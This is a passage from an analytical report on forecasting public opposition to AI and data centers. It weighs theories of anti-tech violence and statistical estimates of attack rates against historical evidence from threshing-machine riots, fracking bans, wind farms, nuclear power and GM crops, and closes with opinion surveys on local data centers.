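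Hundreds of millions of people have such grievances, but hardly any have attacked anyone. Veilleux-Lepage responds that the grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but far from sufficient. That is reasonable, but it means the theory can at best identify where an attack is less unlikely. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* rightly notes that he doesn't try to predict how often attacks will happen.

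The incidents fit the part about blame best. Gibson had publicly backed a particular project, and Altman is the most famous person in the industry. Concentrated harm fits Indianapolis but not San Francisco, because the extinction Moreno-Gama wrote about would harm everyone. Veilleux-Lepage treats fear of extinction as a special case in which the harm lies in the future, but allowing that exception means concentrated harm is no longer a necessary condition.

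It is harder to judge whether official channels seemed closed. Opponents of data centers had won restrictions in hundreds of US counties by late 2026, so the channels were open in many places. Moreno-Gama had also belonged to a group that campaigns lawfully for a pause in AI development, according to the Soufan Center. He may have decided that its methods were hopeless, but that explanation can be applied to almost any attacker after the fact. A fairer test would be to record, before any attack, whether opponents could still stop each project through official channels, and then compare threats in counties that could decide on a project with those in counties that a state had overruled.

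### Do guarded executives put local officials at risk?

Veilleux-Lepage also expects attackers to choose easier targets as executives hire more guards. Local officials are a likely substitute because they vote on projects, live nearby and rarely have protection.

There is good evidence for this kind of displacement outside AI. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but that other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. The evidence from AI is much weaker. The Soufan Center thinks displacement is already visible, because local officials receive some of the most threatening messages. But these officials would receive threats even if no executive had a guard, since they decide whether to approve data centers.

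The dates don't support the displacement theory either. The shooting in Indianapolis came four days before the attack on Altman, so a security response to that attack can't have caused the shooting. Displacement is still possible, because executives may already have increased their protection after a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Later targets don't show a consistent shift toward easier ones, since a research institute in Montreal is an easy target and the White House is among the hardest. To test the theory, researchers would need dated records of spending on executive security and of threats to officials.

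### Lubrano's anti-technology extremism

Lubrano puts more weight on ideology. In his account, anti-technology extremists see technology as one connected system that threatens both humanity and the planet, and believe time is running out. They attack people to set an example for others, and infrastructure to hasten the system's collapse. The attackers mostly don't coordinate, but they choose similar targets because they share this view of technology, which appears among anarchists, eco-fascists and people with no affiliation.

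This explains the European cells better than anger over AI alone does. It also fits Moreno-Gama's statement in his document that he "must lead by example" if he was going to ask others to kill. In other respects he fits less well, because the affidavit describes a fear of AI in particular, and wanting to stop AI doesn't commit anyone to opposing electricity or trains.

Lubrano's forecast is the weakest part of his work. He concludes that violence is escalating, but he also says that nobody has a clear overview of how many attacks occur or where, so a list of recent attacks may reflect only that people have started looking for them. His own history also includes a network that has become much less active in recent years, the Latin American eco-extremist group Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which claimed 48 attacks after 2011.

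### What three attacks in a month can show

The United States had three incidents within a week in April 2026, if one counts the unexplained gunfire. Suppose that attacks occur independently at a constant average rate, so that their number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. The rates compatible with three attacks lie between a lower limit L, at which three or more would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and an upper limit U, at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

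1 − e⁻ᴸ(1 + L + L²/2) = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.6

e⁻ᵁ(1 + U + U²/2 + U³/6) = 0.025, so U ≈ 8.8

The true rate could therefore be about seven attacks a year or more than a hundred. The count itself also depends on the coder.

| Incidents counted in April 2026 | Number | 95 percent interval for the monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis and the attack on Altman | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| Also the gunfire of April 12 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
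| Also Pisa | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |

These intervals are still too optimistic, because people became interested in April only after seeing the cluster. Even with a steady average rate of one attack every two months, any given month would have a 1.4 percent chance of three or more attacks, and the chance of at least one such month in two years would be 29 percent.

A longer record narrows the estimate only slowly. Twelve attacks in a year would give an interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 a month, which is still too wide to distinguish a steady rate from one that had doubled. If one attack inspires another, the attacks aren't independent, and a short burst is even weaker evidence of the long-run rate.

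The rate of attacks also depends on how many people could have been attacked. Miklian's inventory has 2,191 data center projects. If five local officials publicly supported each one (an invented figure), there were about 11,000 potential targets, and one shooting among them gives a rate of 1 in 11,000. With a single event, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 2,000. Even at the upper end, any one official's risk of being shot at is tiny. Threats are far more common and would be a better series to track if councils recorded them the same way every year.

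### The phone mast fires of 2020

Britain had a wave of attacks on phone masts in the spring of 2020, when rumors circulated on social media that 5G mobile networks caused or spread Covid-19. People burned masts, including some that had no 5G equipment. The trade body Mobile UK had counted 77 attacks by early May, after about five weeks. The total eventually reached about 90, so most of the attacks happened in those first weeks.

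Social media companies removed the rumors, police made arrests, and the government began to relax the lockdown, all at about the same time. A court jailed one arsonist for three years that June, but by then the fires were already rare. It is impossible to say which of these ended the wave, or whether it would have ended anyway.

When attacks on masts reached about 15 a week, the increase was clear without calculating a Poisson interval. No similar increase has followed the attack on Altman. There were a few serious incidents in the next seven months. Some attacks surely went unreported, but newspapers would hardly have missed dozens of fires at AI sites.

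Data centers are also unlikely targets for a wave of this kind, since most have fences and guards, while phone masts stood unguarded in thousands of neighborhoods. License-plate cameras and robotaxis are much more like the masts, and OPB reported in August 2026 that people were already vandalizing Flock's cameras. If rumors or anger ever produce a sudden wave of sabotage against AI, it will probably start with equipment on the street.

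### Police warnings and arrests at meetings

US agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a security problem. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) summarizes press reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI warned in May 2026 of large protests and violent extremism aimed at AI and data centers.

A new category makes sense partly because, as the Counter Extremism Project explains, counterterrorism systems are designed to find organizations, money and a defined ideology, and someone who attacks a data center may have none of these. Prosecutors also link the word "terrorism" to a purpose. After the attack on Altman, US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. That standard depends on violence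 and intent, so a resident who speaks against a data center doesn't meet it.

The objection is that monitoring rarely stays within such a standard. A warning that covers both large protests and violent extremism already groups a lawful activity with a crime. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage caution against equating organized opposition with extremism, according to The National.

Police who screened opponents of data centers for future attackers would spend nearly all their time on innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100,000 Americans campaign actively against data centers and five of them will commit an attack. A screening method that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,004 suspects, of whom four, or 0.4 percent, would be dangerous. The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking for evidence of a specific target,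 reconnaissance and preparation instead of opposition to AI, which would make the list much shorter.

Arrests at public meetings are distinct from threats, though news stories often report them together. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) reports that by early August, US police had arrested at least 37 people protesting against data centers. Most had acted peacefully, and most had broken minor rules. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes both arrests of residents and threats against local officials.

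Threats may be a sign of escalation, but the number of arrests depends partly on how strictly officials run their meetings. If a board starts removing everyone who speaks past a time limit, arrests will rise even though residents behave as before. Forecasters should therefore count threats and arrests separately.

### Does repression prevent escalation?

Arrests and surveillance can reduce violence by making it riskier, or increase it by angering people and convincing them that peaceful methods don't work. In a 1987 model by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, a government that represses peaceful tactics pushes its opponents toward violent ones, while repressing violent tactics pushes them toward peaceful ones.

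One of the best statistical tests of whether government measures deter political violence or provoke more of it comes from Northern Ireland. In 2009 the criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British measures against political violence there between 1969 and 1992. They used a hazard model to estimate how the risk of a new attack changed after each measure. The risk clearly fell after only one, a large military operation in 1972. Overall, they found more support for backlash than for deterrence.

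Studies of protest movements support the same conclusion, including della Porta's findings on clashes with police. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared anti-nuclear movements and found that governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation. But governments may negotiate more readily with movements that were never likely to become violent, so negotiation may have done less to prevent escalation than it appears.

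These cases involved armed organizations or mass movements, so they are an uncertain guide to a zoning hearing in Indiana. Still, they give little reason to expect that arresting people for speaking too long will make officials safer. Prosecuting someone who has thrown a firebomb is different, because it stops that person and leaves lawful opponents alone. Researchers could test the effect of arrests at meetings by pairing counties with similar disputes, one where police removed speakers and one where they did not, and comparing the threats officials reported over the next six months.

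## Evidence from earlier technologies

Most disputes over AI are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. Earlier conflicts over threshing machines, nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops lasted long enough for researchers to compare places that fought a technology with places that accepted it.

### Machine breakers

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, though many of them earned their living on machines. Nottinghamshire stocking makers smashed knitting frames of a kind their trade had used for two centuries, mainly because the owners cut pay or turned out shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked newer machines that did their job. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) cites research that traces the Luddite riots to many causes besides mechanization.

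The evidence is much better for the Captain Swing riots, in which English farm workers burned barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines between 1830 and 1832. Hand threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared the locations of threshing machines with court and newspaper records of riots in 9,674 parishes. They located the machines through advertisements in almost 119,000 issues of regional newspapers and through official farm surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine, about twice the 13.6 percent rate in the others. Still, nearly three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot.

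That comparison could mislead. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects the number of machines but has no other route to the number of riots. Early machines paid off only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. After adjustment for other differences, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with none. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

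0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine cannot be literally correct, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then have caused 3,900 riots, and only about 3,000 took place. The estimate is probably too high because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If the data include only one in nine of the machines that existed, each machine caused about 0.7 riots. This figure is rough but more believable.

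Soil didn't predict unrest before 1830, which supports the method. But wheat farms may have employed more workers over the winter, who might have rioted after a bad harvest even without machines. The study adjusts for the share of people in farming and for how well the land suited cereals in general, so this probably accounts for only part of the result.

In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center, where laborers had other jobs available, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons and laborers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep to get by. The soil instrument is too weak to use within these smaller groups, so both findings are correlations. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth concluded that governments need welfare systems to support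 people whose jobs disappear. He may be right, but the study lacked the data to test how poor relief affected the riots.

Threshing machines were a better guide to where people rioted than to when. Andrew Meikle invented the thresher in 1786, and farmers bought it in growing numbers after 1810. The riots came in 1830, after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. A forecaster with a complete map of the machines in 1820 could have identified the counties at risk but would have had no good basis for predicting the year.

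The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. A working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that, for decades, farmers in the affected areas adopted less new technology and inventors there patented less. The published article's abstract and conclusions omit this finding, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### Strikes in electrified Sweden

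In early twentieth-century Sweden, threshers again lost work to a new machine, the electric motor. Molinder and colleagues found no significant increase in strikes by farm workers when electricity arrived, but strikes increased in industry and services, where employers were hiring.

The Swedish state built a power line to connect two large hydroelectric plants, and parishes between the plants got electricity mainly because of their location. The researchers compared the change in strikes in 192 of these parishes with the change elsewhere, using maps of the grid from 1906, 1911 and 1916. The chance that a parish had any strike in a four-year period rose by about eight percentage points. By their main measure, strikes rose by 11 percent and the number of strikers by 42 percent.

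Most of the extra strikes were for higher wages. Wage strikes rose by almost 10 percent, while strikes against layoffs or wage cuts rose by 3 percent. The researchers found only two strikes in the dataset that openly aimed to block a new technology. Electricity increased the local labor force by about 11 percent, so workers became harder to replace and could ask for more.

The Swedish farmhands had as much reason to object as Captain Swing's followers, but many could leave for factory work. In newly electrified parishes, the share of people in agriculture fell by 2.3 percentage points. The farmhands were also badly organized, with no lasting national union until 1918. Both studies suggest that displaced workers are less likely to rebel when they can find other work nearby, though in Sweden it's hard to separate the effect of other jobs from that of weak unions.

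The Swedish result bears on which strikes an AI forecast should count. If a company adopts AI, becomes more profitable and then faces a strike for higher pay, AI may have contributed to the strike, but the workers are not trying to stop the deployment. A forecast of days of work lost should include such strikes, while a forecast of opposition to AI should leave them out. They may outnumber the strikes that are explicitly about AI.

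### Twenty communities that could have protested

Caprettini and Voth could measure the effect of the machines because their data included the 86 percent of parishes where nobody rioted. Researchers who study social movements more often start with a famous movement and look for its causes.

In *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) instead chose communities at risk of opposition, whether or not anybody had objected. They studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects with enough environmental risk to require a federal review. Only one developed an opposition movement, according to McAdam in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, and even that one was tame and brief. There were 28 protests, 24 of them in the same community, so at most five communities had any. Nobody was hurt or arrested, and in almost a third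 of the communities people came to welcome the project for its jobs.

Suppose someone had studied only the community with the movement. It faced a risky project and it organized, so the risk looks like a sufficient explanation. But the other 19 communities faced risky projects too:

P(risky project | movement) = 1/1 = 100 percent

P(movement | risky project) = 1/20 = 5 percent

A study of famous protests estimates how often protests began with a threat, but a forecaster needs to know how often threats lead to protests. Adding more famous protests wouldn't help, because each of them would also begin with a threat, and the study would still omit the threats that led to no protest.

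The 5 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from one movement in 20 places, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 25 percent. McAdam and Boudet were also looking for a sustained movement, which takes much more than a crowded hearing or a single lawsuit. The figure shouldn't be used as the chance that a county will restrict data centers. In Miklian's records, that chance is about 13 percent in the five months after the month of announcement.

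McAdam concludes that objective threats predict very little unless people come to see them as threats and an existing group, such as a church, takes up the cause. An experiment by the sociologist William Gamson and colleagues is consistent with this. They paid 33 groups of strangers to discuss a legal case, and the man in charge gradually pressed them to make statements that would help an oil company. The abuse was obvious, but slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. A forecaster can't observe in advance how residents will see a project, but can find out whether the town has a group that has fought something before.

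### Wind farms

A sample of 20 can show that movements are rare, but it is too small to show much about what distinguishes the exceptions. In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) studied 1,184 wind projects in the United States and 231 in Canada from 2000 to 2016. They matched almost 36,000 news articles to the projects, and student coders looked for protests, lawsuits, attempts to block a project by law or permit, and hostile letters to the editor. A project counted as opposed only if at least three articles described opposition to it.

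By that standard, 17 percent of the American projects and 18 percent of the Canadian ones faced opposition. The American rate rose from 13 percent in the first half of the period to 19 percent in the second. Protests occurred at 37 percent of the opposed American projects, or about 6 percent of all American projects. The median crowd was 23 people, as small as the crowds at many data center protests.

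Bigger projects met more opposition, as did those in the Northeast, where the rate was 31 percent. Community ownership seems to have reduced opposition. The study's figures imply that about 12 percent of American projects with a community stake faced opposition, compared with 18 percent of the rest. The local Republican vote made no difference. In Canada, the chance of opposition was four to five percentage points higher where median income was $10,000 higher.

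The most disputed finding is that American wind projects were more likely to face opposition in places with more white and fewer Hispanic residents. Stokes and colleagues call the ability to block clean energy a form of "energy privilege", but Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reports that experts disagree about what the result means. Software that guesses race from names estimated a 92 percent chance that a person named in the articles was white, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the areas with wind projects were 89 percent white. Residents of whiter areas may also have more money, more time or better access to officials, and any of these could be the real predictor.

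The dataset probably understates how often opposition succeeds, because its main American source lists projects only once they are well advanced. When the researchers checked a separate list of 42 opposed projects, 25 were missing from their data, and nearly all of those had been canceled. An earlier study of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States found opposition to 36 percent, about twice the national rate. The study's broader definition of opposition may explain some of that gap, but a list of proposals also includes projects that were canceled early. Counts of opposition to data centers that start from buildings under construction would miss such projects too.

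Canada also offers some evidence on preemption. After Ontario took away local governments' power to block wind projects, it hosted 78 percent of the opposed projects in Canada but only 38 percent of all Canadian projects. Opponents protested at 76 percent of the opposed Canadian projects, twice the American share. This fits the prediction that people who lose their say in local decisions will protest. But Ontario was also building turbines unusually quickly, so the loss of local control may not be the only reason.

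### Fracking bans

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil or gas by pumping liquid into rock at high pressure. New York State held up its first permits for modern fracking in 2008 while it reviewed the environmental risks, and towns used the delay to pass their own bans. *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) followed all 994 of the state's towns and cities from March 2010 to July 2013, using a hazard model like those for data center restrictions. During that period, 164 of them passed a ban or moratorium.

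Municipalities near proposed gas wells were among the least likely to ban them. Only three of the 65 municipalities within 10 miles of a proposed well did so (4.6 percent), compared with 16.5 percent across the state. The rate was highest about 40 miles away and then fell again. Dokshin argues that the risk of pollution and heavy traffic worried people over a wide area, but only landowners near the planned wells could expect to earn money by leasing their land. Where landowners had formed a coalition to bargain with gas companies, municipalities adopted bans at about half the rate.

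Dokshin found campaigns to ban fracking in 245 municipalities. After allowing for other differences, campaigns were about as likely near a proposed well as 40 miles away, but those near wells usually failed. In one town that passed a ban, with a well planned 15 miles away, 95 people spoke at four hearings, 21 of them in favor of fracking. The median supporter owned 87 acres and the median opponent fewer than three.

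Party became a useful predictor of fracking bans in New York towns only halfway through the record. In March 2010, a town's Democratic vote had no effect on its chance of passing a ban. By July 2013, towns with a Democratic vote about 12 points higher passed bans at more than twice the rate. Fracking had become a national issue in between, and nine places with no gas-bearing shale beneath them passed bans. A forecaster who fitted a model to the first year would have dropped party as a predictor and then done badly in the third. The November 2026 ballot votes on data centers didn't follow party lines either, but that could change quickly, as it did in New York.

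Bans also clustered within counties. Each time a town acted, the hazard for the remaining towns in its county rose by 12 percent. That is clearer evidence of spread than Miklian found for data centers, although here too neighbors may have acted at similar times without copying one another. Walsh, Bird and Heintzelman (2015), in *What Factors Drive Local Regulation of Fracking?*, also studied New York and, like Dokshin, found that towns were more likely to adopt restrictions if they had more Democrats, had more educated residents or lay on one of the shale formations.

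It takes some care to compare the speed of this wave with that of data center restrictions. A rate of 16.5 percent over 41 months works out to a monthly hazard of about 0.44 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.165)^(1/41) ≈ 0.0044

This is half the rate at which American counties with no data center project restricted data centers in 2026. But Miklian counts a county as restricting data centers once any government in it does, and a New York county contains about 17 towns and cities. If each town or city had independently banned fracking at a rate of 0.44 percent a month, a county would have had about a 7 percent chance each month of getting its first ban. The clustering of bans within counties lowers that figure, but fracking bans may still have spread faster than data center restrictions, at least in New York.

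### Nuclear power in four countries

New York's towns could ban fracking because the law left land use to them. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared anti-nuclear movements of the 1970s and early 1980s in four democracies to see what happens when governments differ in how much say they give opponents. He sorted the countries by how open they were to new demands and how well they could carry out their policies.

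| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Main tactics | Result for nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Party politics, a referendum | Planned phase-out |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings, lawsuits, ballot measures | Long delays |
| West Germany | No | No | Marches, site occupations, lawsuits | Long delays |
| France | No | Yes | Marches, site occupations | Little change |

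Kitschelt argues that opponents' tactics depend on how open the political system is. Swedes and Americans worked mostly through official channels, while French and West German opponents were more likely to confront the police at building sites. In his account, whether protest succeeds depends largely on the state's ability to carry out policy. France, with its strong central government, built its reactors despite the protests. Protest there was as widespread as in countries where opponents caused delays, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*.

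The comparison covers only four countries, one in each category, so any other difference between them could explain the pattern just as well. France, for example, had little coal or gas of its own. American utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs had soared. It is similarly hard to tell whether opposition caused the cancellation of data centers.

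The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Kitschelt treats West Germany as closed, whereas Resources lists it with Switzerland and Sweden as a country where the public had official channels of influence, because opponents there made good use of the courts and the federal system. Both descriptions are reasonable, since parties and ministries excluded the opponents but the courts gave them access. But if two experts can classify the same country in opposite ways after the fact, critics have a point when they call political opportunity poorly measured.

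Later research has complicated the theory. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 wealthy countries up to the 1986 Chernobyl accident and found that public opinion, conflict within the elite and political institutions all affected nuclear programs, in ways that depended on the movement's demands. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither a hostile public nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. Forecasts of AI policy based only on polls and crowd sizes could easily be wrong for the same reason.

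### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops won more in Europe than opponents of nuclear power did. From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops. Several governments had said they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Approvals had resumed by then, but mostly for imports. In 2015 the EU let member states ban GM cultivation in their territory, and more than half did. European farmers have grown only one GM crop on a large scale, an insect-resistant maize planted chiefly in Spain.

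Activists also destroyed field trials. In July 1999, police arrested 28 Greenpeace members for cutting down GM maize in a field in Norfolk, England, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The French biologist Marcel Kuntz has listed about 80 attacks on trials run by universities and public institutes in Europe. His list leaves out companies' trials, so the total is a minimum. It also can't supply a base rate. European rules helped the attackers by requiring governments to publish the trials' locations.

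The attacks probably didn't stop the approvals. The best-known French group of crop destroyers, the Faucheurs Volontaires, formed in 2003, when the freeze was already more than four years old. Supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients because customers didn't want them, and the mad cow epidemic had left Europeans with little trust in official assurances about food. The attacks may have had more effect later. A company that can't complete a trial lacks the data it needs for an approval, and some companies gave up. In 2012 the German firm BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States.

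By 2000, American farmers were planting GM seed on more than half of their soybean fields. Europe had largely refused to grow GM crops, but its farmers fed imported GM soy to their animals. A county that bans data centers while its residents keep using chatbots is in much the same position.

### Where AI resembles these cases

The table compares the earlier technologies with the two kinds of AI deployment that have produced the most opposition. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

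| Technology | Visible site | Who bears the local cost | Speed of spread | Substitutes | Can firms move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Yes | Hired farm workers | Decades | Hand threshing | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Neighbors | Decades | Coal, oil, gas | Rarely |
| Fracking | Yes | Neighbors without a lease | A few years | Other energy | Only within the shale |
| Wind farms | Yes | Neighbors | One to two decades | Other energy | To other windy places |
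| GM crops | If the location is public | Uncertain | A few years in the US | Ordinary crops | Yes |
| AI data centers | Yes | Neighbors, electricity customers | A few years | Data centers elsewhere | Yes, before construction |
| AI software at work | No | Workers | Months to years | Human labor | Yes |

Data centers seem most similar to wind farms and fracking wells because they are large, stay in one place, and usually need approval. If the wind study is a guide, bigger data centers should attract more opposition, and giving residents a share of the profits should reduce it.

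The comparison with fracking only partly holds. Gas companies leased land from many owners, and in the town with the four hearings they held leases on over 40 percent of the land. A data center developer may buy a single farm, which gives few neighbors a reason to speak in favor, so there should be no protected zone around the site like the one around the gas wells. The county records support this, since counties with a project have restricted data centers more often than counties without one. If developers spread payments more widely, the fracking pattern might return, which could be tested by comparing projects with and without such payments.

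A community loses less by refusing a technology if it can be built elsewhere and residents can still use what it provides. A village that turned away a threshing machine kept its jobs but paid more to thresh its grain, whereas a county that turns away a data center loses tax revenue but its residents can still use every AI product. We should therefore expect more local restrictions than a poll on AI's usefulness would suggest, but each should have less effect because the developer can try another county. Opponents of a gas field didn't have that problem because the developer couldn't move the gas deposit.

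AI software at work has no good match in the table, because it has no site to picket and can arrive in an ordinary software update. Threshing machines come closest in terms of who bears the losses, and their history suggests watching places where one kind of work supports many people and other jobs are scarce. A town that depends on call centers fits that description better than a big city where the same number of people lose the same jobs. But the Swing rioters could find the machines and break them. Caprettini and Voth also note that the thresher took away most of a winter's earnings in whole regions at once, while more recent technologies have spread gradually and affected small parts of the workforce. AI could follow either pattern.

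### Is AI too different?

There are serious reasons to disregard the evidence from earlier technologies. AI can write, diagnose, drive and aim weapons, whereas a threshing machine does one job. AI also improves within months, so the thing people oppose may have changed by the time they organize. It may threaten not only laborers but also lawyers and programmers, who have money, votes and professional bodies. Opponents can also use AI for free, if unreliable, legal help, which no earlier movement could get from the technology it opposed. One resident, for example, used ChatGPT to write a complaint against Project Jupiter.

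The choice of cases is also a problem. Researchers tend to study threshing machines, nuclear power and GM crops because people fought them, and rarely study opposition to the refrigerator or the elevator. McAdam and Boudet's criticism of research on movements therefore also applies to research on technologies, and averaging over the famous cases would make resistance look far more common than it is.

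Few useful forecasts concern AI as a whole. A forecaster who wants to know whether a county board will block a data center with noisy fans and a large power demand can learn a good deal from how boards treated wind turbines, regardless of what the servers compute. Earlier technologies are a much weaker guide to questions without a precedent, such as how people would react if AI replaced a tenth of office workers in two years. For those questions, forecasters can use older cases to decide what to watch, but not to produce a numerical estimate.

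The selection problem is also smaller within a technology than between technologies. Dokshin included every municipality in New York, and Caprettini and Voth included nearly 10,000 parishes, so their findings about which places resist don't depend on fracking or threshing being typical technologies. Those findings might still not apply to AI. To test this, a forecaster can take a predictor from an older dispute, such as payments to landowners or project size, state in advance whether it should raise or lower opposition, and check whether it improves forecasts for data centers announced afterward. If it doesn't, the forecaster should drop it, even if there is a plausible explanation for why it would matter.

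## Surveys and experiments on who would act

Protest and strike records leave out people who dislike an AI deployment but do nothing about it, and they are probably most of its opponents. Surveys can reach them, but a forecaster needs to know more than how many people object, because only a small share of objectors ever act.

### A building nearby, AI in general, and jobs

Pollsters get different answers depending on whether they ask about a local building, AI as a whole or jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll on AI as a whole by the research center AP-NORC, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has results on jobs from March.

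| Subject | Survey of US adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data center | Gallup, March 2–18, 2026 | Favor or oppose one in your area to support AI? | 71% oppose |
| Local data center | University of Virginia, June 2026, about 3,200 people | Nearly the same, with "no opinion" as an option | 65% oppose |
| Local data center | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026, 1,320 people | Oppose or support new ones in your area, or neither? | 61% oppose |
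| AI in general | Annenberg Public Policy Center, same people | Effect on the country over ten years? | 39% negative, 18% positive |
| AI in general | Labow, September 24–28, 2026, 2,140 people | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Jobs | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Effect on the number of jobs? | 7 in 10 expect fewer |

The Annenberg figures are the most useful for comparing subjects because the same people answered questions about data centers and about AI's effects. Far more of them opposed a data center nearby than expected AI to harm the country. They were more pessimistic about employment, where the share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting benefit by 46 percentage points. None of these questions covered AI in the respondent's own workplace, so the answers are weak evidence of who would join a dispute there.

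Opposition to a local data center is also unusually high, even for an unpopular type of facility. In the same month, Gallup asked a parallel question about nuclear plants, and 53 percent opposed having one in their area. The highest opposition to a local nuclear plant since 2001 is 63 percent.

Wording can still change the result a lot. In a Politico poll from early 2026, 37 percent supported a data center in their area and 28 percent opposed it, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center added $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Even if the roughly 35 percent who took neither side at first had all leaned against it, opposition would have been only 63 percent, so the undecided can't fully explain the gap with Gallup's 71 percent.

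Opinion has also changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 Heatmap poll in which 44 percent supported data centers and 42 percent opposed them, but by the following summer a poll from that autumn no longer reflected opinion well.

University of Virginia researchers think opposition to data centers is really about AI, based on a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their merits but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. Annenberg's results suggest otherwise, since opposition to local data centers rose while views of AI stayed flat. Both could be right if a steady dislike of AI companies explains why data centers face more opposition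 than warehouses, and news about bills and water explains why that opposition rose.

Surveys from other countries mostly cover AI in general. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over in April 2026. Forty-eight percent would rather avoid AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity, yet 43 percent expected to use it. According to the college's summary, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. Expecting unrest is a prediction about other people, so it shouldn't count as willingness to take part.

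Almost two thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The campaign, which wants regulation, also writes that most Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46 percent.

### From sympathizers to marchers

In their classic 1987 study of the gap between opinion and action, the Dutch researchers Klandermans and Oegema examined a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against plans to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. They divided participation into four steps. A person has to sympathize with the movement, be reached by its campaign, want to go, and overcome obstacles such as illness or work. The first and last shares in the table come from the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, and the middle two are approximate.

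| Step | Share of everyone | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathized | 74% | – |
| Had heard from the campaign | about 60% | four in five |
| Intended to go | about 10% | one in six |
| Went | 4% | two in five |

Only about 5 percent of the sympathizers (4 / 74) went, even though it was one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history. More than half of the people who intended to go stayed home.

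These shares can't be applied to a zoning dispute. In an American county where 65 percent of 100,000 adults oppose a data center, the Dutch rate would produce about 3,500 protesters, but the crowds on July 18, 2026 probably averaged between 14 and 70. The Dutch peace movement's national campaign reached most of its sympathizers, whereas a new neighborhood group may reach a few hundred people.

A small group can therefore gain more from reaching people than from persuading them. When opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in the Annenberg surveys, the pool of potential protesters grew by about a quarter. If the other steps stay the same, a group that contacts 20 percent of opponents instead of 10 percent doubles its turnout.

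Residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had an accident in 1979, gave similar reasons for staying out of the campaign against restarting it. Only 13 percent of those who agreed with the local protest group's goals took part in its activities. Among the rest, 26 percent didn't know that the group existed and 8 percent said nobody had invited them, according to *Micromobilization*. Only 5 percent said that others could do the job, as a deliberate free rider would. People may not admit to free riding, but those who said they didn't know about the group were probably telling the truth.

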